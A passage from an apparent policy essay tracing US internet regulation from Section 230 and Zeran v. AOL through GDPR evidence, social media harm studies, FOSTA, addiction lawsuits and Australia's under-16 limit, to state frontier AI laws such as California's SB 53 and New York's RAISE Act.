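Congress also wanted to regulate online content. Part of the 1996 Act, the Communications Decency Act, made it a crime to send indecent material to children online. The Supreme Court struck down its main provisions in 1997 because they violated the constitutional right to free speech. So the lack of federal rules on online indecency was partly due to the Court overruling Congress.

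### Section 230 and a false restaurant review

The same Act included Section 230, sponsored by Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden. They wanted to encourage online services to screen offensive material and to keep the federal government from doing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) traces the law to two court decisions about early online services.

Both cases depended on an old distinction in the law of defamation, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. A newspaper is as responsible for a defamatory letter it prints as if it had written it. A newsstand is responsible only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the paper contained. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, which did not edit the forum in question, like a newsstand. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy like a newspaper because it used software and volunteers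 to remove offensive messages. Prodigy faced more liability than CompuServe because it had tried to keep its message boards clean, a result Cox called "backward".

Suppose a diner falsely claims on a review site that a restaurant has rats in its kitchen, and the restaurant loses customers. The owner can sue the diner under any of these rules, but the site's liability depends on which rule applies.

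| Rule | Kind of site | Is the site liable for the review? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CompuServe decision, 1991 | Does not edit reviews | Only if it knew about the false claim or had reason to know |
| Prodigy decision, 1995 | Removes offensive reviews | Yes, even if nobody there had seen this one |
| Section 230, as most courts read it | Either kind | No, even after the owner complains |

The last row describes the first of Section 230's two main protections, under which a service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provides. The second covers removal. If the site takes down another diner's post in good faith because it considers the post harassing, that diner can't win damages for the removal.

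Section 230's protections have limits. If the site's own staff wrote the review, the owner can sue the site. Section 230 also doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions or claims about copyright and other intellectual property. And it didn't formally stop the government from regulating the internet. The House had passed a clause denying the FCC new authority over the internet, but House and Senate negotiators removed it.

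### *Zeran v. America Online*

Section 230 did not clearly settle whether a service is liable for a defamatory post once it knows about it. A federal appeals court decided the question in November 1997 in *Zeran v. America Online*, a case brought by Kenneth Zeran, who ran a business from his home in Seattle. Wilkinson (1997) gives the facts as Zeran alleged them.

On 25 April 1995, six days after a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City, an unknown person posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's number. Zeran received angry calls and death threats, and complained to AOL the same day. An AOL employee promised to remove the post, but more advertisements appeared over the next few days. By 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. The next day a radio announcer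 in Oklahoma City read out the first advertisement and urged listeners to call.

Zeran argued that Section 230 protected AOL only from being treated like a newspaper, and that AOL should be liable as a newsstand would be because he had told it about the posts. The court disagreed, holding that a distributor is legally one kind of publisher and that a service that receives a complaint must decide, as a publisher does, whether to keep or remove the post.

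The court also had practical reasons. AOL had millions of users, and investigating every complaint would have been an impossible burden. A service that risked damages for keeping a post, but not for removing it, would tend to remove anything that drew a complaint, whether or not the complaint was true. It would also have a reason not to look for harmful posts, since knowing about them would make it liable.

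These are serious arguments, but the result left Zeran with little recourse against the poster or AOL. He could have sued the person behind the hoax, but he said AOL's poor records made it impossible to identify them. Rustad and Koenig argue in *Rebooting Cybertort Law* (2005) that courts stretched Section 230 far beyond its narrow purpose, and they propose requiring services to remove or block unlawful activity once they have actual notice of it. Most other appeals courts followed *Zeran*, although the Congressional Research Service sees signs of a retreat in some recent cases.

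Section 230 went further than light-touch policy because it exempted online services from most of the defamation liability that newspapers and bookshops still faced.

### The 1997 Framework

The Clinton administration set out its policy on online business on 1 July 1997, in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. This was a change of direction. In December 1992 Al Gore, then about to become vice president, had wanted the federal government to build the new high-capacity networks and later hand them to industry. According to Simon, the web then grew too fast for the government to stay in front. The White House now gave five principles:

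1. The private sector should lead.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.
3. Where governments must act, they should aim for a predictable, minimal, consistent and simple legal environment.
4. Governments should recognise what is different about the internet, and should not assume that telephone and broadcasting rules fit it.
5. Electronic commerce should work under consistent rules across borders.

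The administration thought technology was changing so fast that rules would probably be out of date by the time governments finished them, particularly rules that named a specific technology. It also worried that other countries would impose new taxes, licensing requirements and price controls, and it wanted to head these off.

The Framework was a policy paper, not a law, and it included a considerable role for government. The administration wanted stronger copyright protection, action against fraud, and a legal basis for electronic contracts. It also promoted encryption systems that would let the authorities recover keys under certain conditions, which many businesses and civil liberties groups opposed. In *Remarks Announcing the Electronic Commerce Initiative*, Clinton (1997) compared electronic commerce to the Wild West because it lacked basic consumer and copyright protections, and said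 that a hands-off approach "must not mean indifference" about protecting children.

### Privacy and copyright laws of 1998

In October 1998 Congress passed a binding law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. It required websites that were aimed at children under 13, or that knew they were dealing with them, to get a parent's consent before collecting their personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces it. The FTC could already act against companies that deceived their customers, online or offline, and in August 1998 it settled charges that the web host GeoCities had misled users about how it used their data.

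The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protected websites from paying damages for users' copyright infringement, but on conditions. The main procedure works like this:

1. A copyright owner sends the site a notice that identifies the infringing material.
2. The site removes the material promptly and tells the user who posted it.
3. The user can send a counter-notice saying that the removal was a mistake.
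4. The site then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the copyright owner goes to court.

For copyright, Congress adopted something close to the rule that Zeran had asked for, less than a year after he lost. Large sites have handled huge numbers of copyright notices since then, so the court in *Zeran* probably overstated the burden of responding to notices. Its argument about incentives was stronger, because sites do remove lawful material after mistaken or dishonest notices, and many users never send a counter-notice. Defamation is also harder to judge than most copying, since a site usually can't tell whether a damaging claim, such as that a restaurant has rats, is true.

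### What self-regulation achieved

The administration expected industry to protect privacy, help parents control what children saw, and set technical standards. It warned that it would reconsider if companies didn't protect privacy effectively, and said that children's data in particular needed prompt attention.

According to Simon, companies at first thought self-regulation meant that they would develop and sell products while the government removed legal obstacles, but the government meant that they would police privacy and objectionable content. By autumn 1998, 39 companies and 12 trade associations had formed the Online Privacy Alliance, and some industries had written privacy codes. Simon supported private leadership but thought these efforts "just scratch the surface" without a way to punish offenders.

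The early results on privacy were poor. The FTC surveyed more than 1,400 websites for *Privacy Online*, its June 1998 report to Congress. More than 85 per cent of commercial sites collected personal information, and only 14 per cent gave any notice of what they did with it. Among children's sites, 89 per cent collected information from children, and fewer than a tenth gave parents any control. Congress passed the children's privacy law four months later, so self-regulation of children's data lasted only about 15 months after the Framework.

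The threat in the Framework led more sites to post privacy statements, but the government did not carry it out when the sites' protection of adults' privacy fell short. By 2000, 88 per cent of sites in the FTC's random sample posted some kind of privacy statement, but only 20 per cent of those that collected personal information even partly met all four of the FTC's standards, on notice, choice, access and security. A majority of the commissioners asked Congress for a general online privacy law, and Congress didn't pass one.

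Technical tools had mixed success. Reagle (1997), in *W3C Activities Related to the US "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce"*, described two projects at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web. One let any organisation label web content so that parents could block it. The other was to let browsers automatically compare a website's privacy practices with the user's preferences. Parents got filtering software, but the labelling system never became a normal part of the web. The consortium finished the privacy standard in 2002, but few sites used it properly, and it was declared obsolete in 2018.

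Self-regulation did much better where companies needed each other's cooperation. Private bodies kept developing technical standards that let different companies' products work together, and a company that ignored a standard would have a product that didn't work with anyone else's. The administration had also hoped for a contract-based way to settle disputes over web addresses that copied trademarks, and in 1999 the new private body that manages domain names created one. Companies had less reason to avoid collecting too much personal data, because they could make money from it and their customers might never find out.

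### Whether light-touch policy caused the American lead

R Street's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* credits the policy choices of the 1990s with creating an industry that contributed $2.6 trillion to the American economy in 2022, about a tenth of GDP. It counts 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies as American, and blames Europe's shortage of them on bureaucratic and unpredictable rules. R Street is a think tank that favours limited government, and its analyst Adam Thierer has long defended "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technologies without asking first.

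In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), law professor Anupam Chander argues that the usual explanations for Silicon Valley's success, capital and education, leave out American law. Courts and Congress reduced internet companies' liability for their users' defamation and copyright infringement and did not impose strict privacy rules, while European and Asian companies faced greater legal risk.

This argument is most convincing for businesses that depend on what their users post. A review site with millions of posts can't check each one, and under the Prodigy decision it could have owed damages for any of them. An online bookshop that mainly sells its own stock needs this protection much less.

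The internet's early growth is a reason not to give the policies of 1996 to 1998 too much credit. By Oxman's figures, the number of computers connected to the internet rose from 1.3 million in 1993 to more than 16 million in 1997, before the Framework could have had much effect. Amazon and eBay both started before Section 230 became law. A supporter of light-touch policy could answer that the FCC had left data services unregulated since 1971, and that the later decisions reassured investors that this would continue. That seems reasonable, but it also means counting the FCC's telephone rules as part of the policy that worked.

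Other causes were important too:

- **Public research.** The Defense Department funded the network that became the internet, and the National Science Foundation funded its successor. Public money can't explain the whole American lead, though, because Tim Berners-Lee invented the web at a publicly funded laboratory in Europe.
- **Venture capital.** American start-ups could raise far more money from investors willing to take large risks. The industry had grown quickly after 1979, when the government made it easier for pension funds to invest in it, long before anyone had an internet policy.
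- **Market size.** An American company could reach well over 250 million people with one language and one currency. A European company had to deal with many languages and national laws, and most of the European Union opened its telephone markets fully to competition only in 1998.

China's government censored the internet heavily, yet some of the world's largest internet companies grew there, so light-touch policy is not necessary for success on that scale. But China had an enormous market and kept out many American competitors, advantages that smaller countries could not easily copy.

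Europe's liability rules were also closer to America's than the usual contrast implies. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 protected sites from liability for users' posts until the sites knew about the unlawful material, roughly as American copyright law did. If Europe fell behind because of law, its stricter privacy rules or separate national markets may have mattered more than the lack of an equivalent to Section 230.

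Light-touch policy probably helped American internet companies, and Section 230 probably helped some of them a great deal. But the United States had several advantages at once, so comparing it with Europe can't show how much each contributed. R Street wants governments to take the same approach to AI, relying on existing law and the courts when problems appear. However, Section 230 had largely blocked lawsuits against internet companies over harm from users' posts, so the policy R Street praises didn't fully include the safeguard it recommends for AI.

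### What stricter rules cost

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, provides better evidence on the cost of regulation. The law limits how companies may use personal data, gives people rights over their data, and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave. In the quarters after it took effect, the number of new apps fell by half.

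Many of the apps that left had few users, so the apps that were never launched may matter more. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, and if half as many are launched, some of the missing ones would have been popular. The researchers modeled how developers decide to enter and how users choose apps, and estimated that in the long run the law would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

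The fall in entry is large enough to take seriously, but the one-third loss to consumers is less certain because it depends on the model. The law affected developers around the world who wanted European users, so there was no clean group of unaffected apps for comparison. Google was also removing apps under its own rules at the time. The estimate doesn't put a value on the privacy gained, and some of the apps that disappeared may have made money only by collecting data in ways their users would have rejected.

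*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) did have a comparison group and found that European technology companies raised less money, in fewer deals, relative to American ones after the law took effect. The effect might have faded as companies learned to comply. American investors and companies also had to adjust to the law, so they are an imperfect comparison group.

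Both studies suggest that broad privacy rules can discourage new companies, at least for a while. They provide much less evidence about the burden of other tools, such as liability after notice or a safety test for a few very large products. The European law covered almost every business that handled personal data, including developers working alone, who had to meet many of the same requirements as Google.

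## Social media: which harms can be traced to missing rules

Step 3 of the argument for prior approval claims that harm followed because governments did not review the internet and its platforms. This is true of a particular harm only if the harm is real and review before launch could have prevented it. Most of the evidence comes from Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

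Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges in stages. To join, students needed an email address from a college that already had access. Facebook opened to the general public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used the staggered rollout across colleges to estimate how Facebook affected students. They collected the dates when it reached 775 colleges and combined them with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey from 2000 to 2008.

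Suppose Facebook reaches one college a year before another. During that year, the average score for poor mental health rises by three points at the first college and one point at the second. The extra two points are the estimated effect of Facebook. Subtracting the second college's change removes the effect of anything that affected students at both colleges equally, such as a weak job market. The method assumes that both colleges would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Facebook went to more selective colleges first, so that assumption could be wrong, but the researchers got similar results with several other methods.

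Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the average.) This is about a fifth of the effect of losing a job, and equivalent to depression rising from 25 in every hundred students to 27. The harm was greater among students who lived off campus and were more likely to miss out on social events. Braghieri and colleagues think Facebook made it easier for students to compare their lives unfavourably with others'.

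The survey did not record who used Facebook, students reported their own symptoms, and on average only 37 per cent of those invited responded. Braghieri and colleagues also calculate that Facebook could explain about 24 per cent of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. That figure is much less certain than the main result because it depends on what they call relatively strong assumptions.

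### Paying people to leave

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far, which took place before the 2020 American election. The researchers recruited 19,857 adult Facebook users and 15,585 adult Instagram users. They offered a random 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The others received $25 to stay off for one week.

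Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.041. The average effect was equivalent to about four people in a hundred feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the many outcomes they had tested. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs confirmation.

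Fewer than one per cent of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and they may not be typical. Participants spent most of the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment mainly compares Facebook and Instagram with other phone use and provides less evidence about life offline. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, though the independent academics had the final say over the analysis.

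Other studies are weaker. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, young adults chose whether to take a week off social media. People who expect a break to help are more likely to take one, and perhaps more likely to say it helped. According to The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025), several psychologists thought the study had limited value for similar reasons.

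### The dispute over teenagers

Depression and self-harm among American teenagers have risen since about 2012. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause, since teenagers took them up at about the same time. Many other specialists doubt this, noting that studies have produced mixed results and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that it did not show social media changing adolescents' health at the population level.

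Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist and prominent sceptic, combined 27 experiments in a 2024 review and found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had mixed very short experiments with ones that lasted weeks, and that the longer ones showed clearer benefits from cutting down on social media.

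Ferguson's estimate is almost the same as the college study's. The two sides seem to disagree more about whether these studies could detect the harm Haidt describes than about the size of the effects the studies found.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that the experiments mostly could not test Haidt's claim, which is about a whole generation that joined when young. They usually ask individuals to quit for a few weeks after years of use. Suppose a girl leaves Instagram but her classmates stay. She no longer compares herself with their photos, but she also misses the parties they plan there. If the whole class left, nobody would miss out in this way. An experiment on her alone could therefore find little benefit even if the class would gain a lot by leaving together.

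Haidt and members of his lab commented on Felton's paper, but Felton does not fully endorse their view and thinks economic troubles may also have harmed teenagers. The argument shows that small experimental effects don't rule out a large effect on a generation, but it isn't evidence that there was one. The college study is a partial check, because about 85 per cent of students at colleges with access had joined by September 2005, and the effect was still modest. But those students were older than the teenagers Haidt worries about and used a much simpler product.

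Social media has probably harmed some people's mental health, perhaps especially young women's. Nobody has shown that it caused most of the decline in teenagers' mental health.

No American agency required platforms to study their effects on users or to publish what they learned. In 2021 a former employee leaked internal research in which about a third of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. This finding rests only on the girls' own beliefs, but a duty to report such findings would have let outside researchers investigate them earlier.

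### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, collected Facebook data through a personality quiz and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 270,000 people installed the quiz app, but Facebook also let apps collect information about users' friends. Facebook later estimated that Cambridge Analytica might have received data on up to 87 million people, nearly all of whom had never used the app.

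The loss of privacy is well established. There is much less evidence that the data changed the result of the 2016 American election, as some people feared. Britain's privacy regulator investigated the consultancy and concluded in 2020 that it mostly used widely available techniques.

The United States had no general privacy law, but Facebook was already under a binding FTC order. In 2011 the FTC had accused it of deceiving users about privacy, partly because apps used by their friends could still access posts they had limited to friends. The settlement, final in August 2012, banned Facebook from misleading users about privacy and required outside assessments every two years for 20 years.

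The FTC later alleged that Facebook began breaking the order within months. In December 2012 the company removed a warning about friends' apps from its main privacy page. In April 2014 it announced that it would stop giving apps data about users' friends, but it let existing apps keep getting that data for another year. The outside assessments did not solve the problem either, and in 2017 the accounting firm PwC told the FTC that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively.

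Newspapers exposed the affair in March 2018, and in July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for violating the order. The penalty was a record for a privacy case but equaled only about a month of the company's revenue. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it was too weak.

The failure was therefore partly a failure of enforcement. The FTC had identified the danger from friends' apps two to three years before Kogan used one, and its existing order should have reduced that danger. A general privacy law might still have helped, since the FTC usually can't fine a company for deceiving consumers until the company breaks an order. State courts can impose much larger penalties. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech,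 according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Meta plans to appeal.

### Myanmar

Starting in August 2017, Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove about 725,000 of them into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate. The mission called social media's role significant, said Facebook had been useful to people who wanted to spread hatred, and described the company's response as "slow and ineffective".

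The mission did not say how much of the violence Facebook had caused, and called for an independent examination of that question. Facebook was clearly not the only cause. In 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online, violence in the same region displaced more than 100,000 people. But Facebook accepted in November 2018 that it had not done enough to keep people from using its platform to incite violence.

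Facebook had expanded in Myanmar far beyond its ability to read what people posted. The price of a mobile SIM card fell from hundreds of dollars to about $1.50 in 2014, and by 2018 the country had around 18 million Facebook users. Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. Researchers and activists had warned the company about hate speech since at least 2013.

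A rule requiring enough reviewers who knew the local language might have reduced the harm. Myanmar's government was unlikely to impose one to protect the Rohingya, since its army was attacking them and running secret propaganda accounts on Facebook. The government had an online defamation law, which it used against journalists and critics. A rule protecting the Rohingya would probably have had to come from abroad, for example as a duty on American companies to prepare for foreseeable violence in the countries where they operate.

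### What a reviewer could have tested in 2004

In February 2004, Facebook was a directory of Harvard students with profiles and links between friends. Many of the features people now blame for harm came later.

| Date | What changed | What a reviewer could have checked then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2004 | Harvard students could post profiles and connect with friends | Whether outsiders could see the profiles |
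| September 2006 | Facebook added the news feed and opened to anyone aged 13 or over | How widely the feed spread personal news, and whether younger children could join |
| May 2007 | Outside developers could run apps on Facebook | What data an app could collect about a user's friends |
| 2009 | Facebook added the Like button and a default feed that favoured popular posts | Which posts the ranking promoted, and whether people stayed online longer |
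| From 2014 | Cheap phones brought millions of people in Myanmar online | How many reviewers could read Burmese |

The effect on students' mental health may be an exception, because it appeared while Facebook was still simple. But a reviewer would have struggled to detect it. By a standard calculation, a trial comparing two equal groups of students would need more than 4,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.085 standard deviations. If some of the harm came from classmates' use of Facebook, the trial would have to compare whole colleges and include even more students, but in February 2004 Facebook was available at only one college.

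A regulator could have turned the gradual expansion into a trial by choosing at random which colleges got access first and surveying students at all of them. It might have had results by about 2006. Those results might not have kept Facebook off the market. Depression in two more students out of every hundred is a serious harm, but Facebook was also very popular, and in early 2006 nearly three quarters of its users logged in every day. The regulator might reasonably have approved it with a warning.

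Launch review would also have been badly targeted. Facebook was one of many social websites in 2004 and looked no more dangerous than the others, so a rule that covered it would have covered thousands of sites that never became important, including many run by students.

Reviewing each major design change would have worked better for several of these harms. In 2007 a reviewer could have learned what apps collected about users' friends by reading Facebook's instructions for developers. Companies also often test a new feature on some users first, so they have data that a regulator could request. In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to promote posts that drew more comments and reactions. Its researchers warned that the change rewarded outrage, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021.

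The European Union now has a rule of this kind. Under its Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess risks before introducing a new feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks, though they don't need permission to launch it. In April 2024 the European Commission opened a case against TikTok for launching a programme in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing whether it might be addictive. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU.

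The rewards programme was easy to review because it was separate from the rest of TikTok. But engineers adjust ranking systems all the time, and many small changes can add up to a large one without triggering a review. Myanmar is a problem for both approaches because the change there was in the number of users. To catch that, a rule would have to require a new review when a platform grows quickly in a country, even if the product has not changed.

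### The 2018 exception to Section 230

Sex trafficking is a clearer example of a gap in the law. Backpage, a classified ad site, carried many ads for prostitution, some of which advertised trafficked children. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit against the site by three victims because Section 230 protects services from liability for what users post.

Congress responded in April 2018 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. The law lets victims sue websites that knowingly benefit from trafficking, and lets states prosecute some cases that Section 230 had blocked. It also made running a website with the intent to promote prostitution a federal crime, even when no trafficking is involved.

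The law had side effects almost immediately. Craigslist closed its entire American personals section two days after Congress passed the bill, saying it could not take the legal risk. Sex workers lost sites they had used to find and screen clients, and in surveys some reported less income and more violence. These surveys were small and participants chose to take part, so they can't show how common such problems were. The court in *Zeran* had predicted roughly this kind of overreaction by websites.

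FOSTA's benefits are harder to find. Federal agents seized Backpage under existing laws five days before the president signed FOSTA. GAO reported in 2021 that prosecutors had brought charges under the new criminal provision only once in three years. It also found that many sites had moved abroad, which made it harder for the police to gather evidence and find victims. Some victims have since gained from the law. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed one to sue Salesforce for selling business software to Backpage. FOSTA remains in force, after another appeals court rejected a free speech challenge to it the same year.

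Removing immunity can therefore do harm if the new liability is too broad. A narrower law that only let trafficking victims sue would probably have had fewer side effects.

### The trials over addictive design

Thousands of families, school districts and governments have sued social media companies, accusing them of designing their products to be addictive to children. They blame features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which loads new posts for as long as the user keeps scrolling. They sued over the companies' own design choices, hoping to avoid Section 230. In 2023 a Los Angeles judge let negligence claims go ahead on that basis.

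The first of these cases to reach a jury ended on 25 March 2026, a day after a separate verdict against Meta in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

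Most of the later test cases ended without a verdict. A Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta days before trial, after the other companies had settled with him (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). The first school district chosen for trial settled with every company. Claims Journal reported that Meta settled with two other teenagers in late October, around the start of their trial, which left Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant.

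The states have obtained much more money. In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Claims Journal reports settlements of up to $18 billion with nearly every state and territory. Either figure is more than a tenth of Meta's 2024 revenue. The deal cut short a federal jury trial in California at which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was due to testify, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The same month, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harm to young people, according to Scripps News' *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health* (2026).

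These results don't settle the scientific dispute. A jury decides whether a company's negligence harmed one person, which could be true even if the average effect on teenagers is small. Companies also settle for many reasons, including the cost of a long trial. Some critics of the platforms dislike the verdicts. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns readers against celebrating. A common objection to these lawsuits is that infinite scroll would hardly hurt anyone if the posts were dull, so a claim about design is a claim about what users post.

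The cases show that liability can change a product. Meta agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers, which no American regulator had made it do. But the first verdict came 22 years after Facebook's launch.

Part of the problem was again weak enforcement of existing limits. The two teenagers in the October case said they had started using YouTube as early as age three and the other platforms at about nine. The main platforms had long set a minimum age of 13, largely because of the 1998 children's privacy law, but they mostly relied on children to give their real age. The law did not require general sites to check ages.

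### Australia's minimum age

Australia has gone further than the United States. Since December 2025, major platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Platforms that systematically fail to do so can face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. The government compares the age limit to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*.

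AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reported that platforms had removed more than five million accounts by June 2026. That number exaggerates the ban's effect. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or out of use.

The online safety regulator, eSafety, has published more useful figures. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 per cent in December to 42.1 per cent in March, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The share who used social media with or without an account fell less, from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. Most children who had accounts before the age limit took effect still had one or had opened another. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) adds that children's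 use of AI chatbots did not change significantly, so there is no sign yet that they switched to chatbots.

An independent study in the British Medical Journal followed 408 people aged 12 to 17 and also found little change. More than 85 per cent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). About a third had not encountered any age check. Others used fake accounts or accounts borrowed from a friend or relative. Daily use stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16. Since the limit didn't apply to the oldest group, the rise in their use suggests younger participants might also have used social media more without it. The effect may be somewhat larger than the small fall implies, though the study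 is too small to be sure.

The Australian government blames the platforms. In June it announced plans to double the maximum fine and let eSafety demand more evidence from companies, and a Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). By October the government was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*).

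The early studies measured how much children used social media, and it is too soon to know whether the limit has improved their mental health. If enforcement gets better, Australia could provide the kind of evidence that Felton says is missing, because most of a child's classmates would leave the platforms at the same time. That test had barely begun in March, when more than four in five under-16s were still using social media.

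## Frontier AI laws of 2024 to 2026 and the histories invoked for and against them

In 2023 OpenAI called for governments to license powerful AI models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS. Such licences would have been a form of prior approval, but three years later none of the three American states with frontier AI laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. The nearest thing to prior approval in the United States has come from the Trump administration, which has held back particular models under powers that Congress created for other purposes.

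### What the laws and proposals would do

Most of the new laws center on requiring developers to write and publish a document, usually called a safety framework, that explains how they will manage catastrophic risks. Developers set their own rules but can be fined for breaking them. This duty, which the table calls disclosure, fits none of the six tools.

| Measure | Main contents | Tool | Status in early December 2026 |
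| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | Risk assessments, ability to shut a model down, outside audits | Equipment mandate, periodic inspection, incident reporting, liability | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports | Disclosure, incident reporting | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, with faster reports | Disclosure, incident reporting | Takes effect in January 2027 |
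| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus yearly independent audits | Disclosure, incident reporting, periodic inspection | Signed in July 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and security for the most powerful models | Incident reporting, plus general duties to manage risk | Duties began in August 2025 |
| White House recommendations | One federal law in place of state AI laws | Light-touch policy, pre-emption | Published in March 2026 |
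| FRONTIER Act | Published frameworks, incident reports, licensed outside verifiers | Disclosure, incident reporting, periodic inspection | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 |
| Federal limits on particular models | Export controls and pressure on developers | Prior approval in effect | First limits lifted within weeks |
| Industry body modelled on FINRA | Standards set and enforced by the industry | Depends on its powers | Proposal |
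| Amodei's plan | Compulsory outside testing, government power to block risky training | Prior approval | Proposal |

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations in training. A developer would have had to assess a model's risks before release and be able to shut it down completely. The shutdown requirement was an equipment mandate, much like the one for train brakes. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it left that judgement to the developer and didn't require an official to agree. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law review note by Keith Lindsey, points out that this fell well short of the rule for new medicines.

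Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and commissioned advice from a group of academics. In June 2025 the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which emphasised transparency. SB 53 followed that September. New York's legislature also passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December instead follows SB 53, an approach that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls "trust but verify".

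All three state laws also require a developer to publish a report on a new model by the time the model is released, but nobody has to accept the report. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* infers that regulators care more about whether companies can show they have thought about safety than about how they achieve it. The rules on incidents are stricter. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states.

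Think tanks that generally favour markets disagree about these laws. AEI calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The R Street Institute lists the RAISE Act among the ten worst state AI policies.

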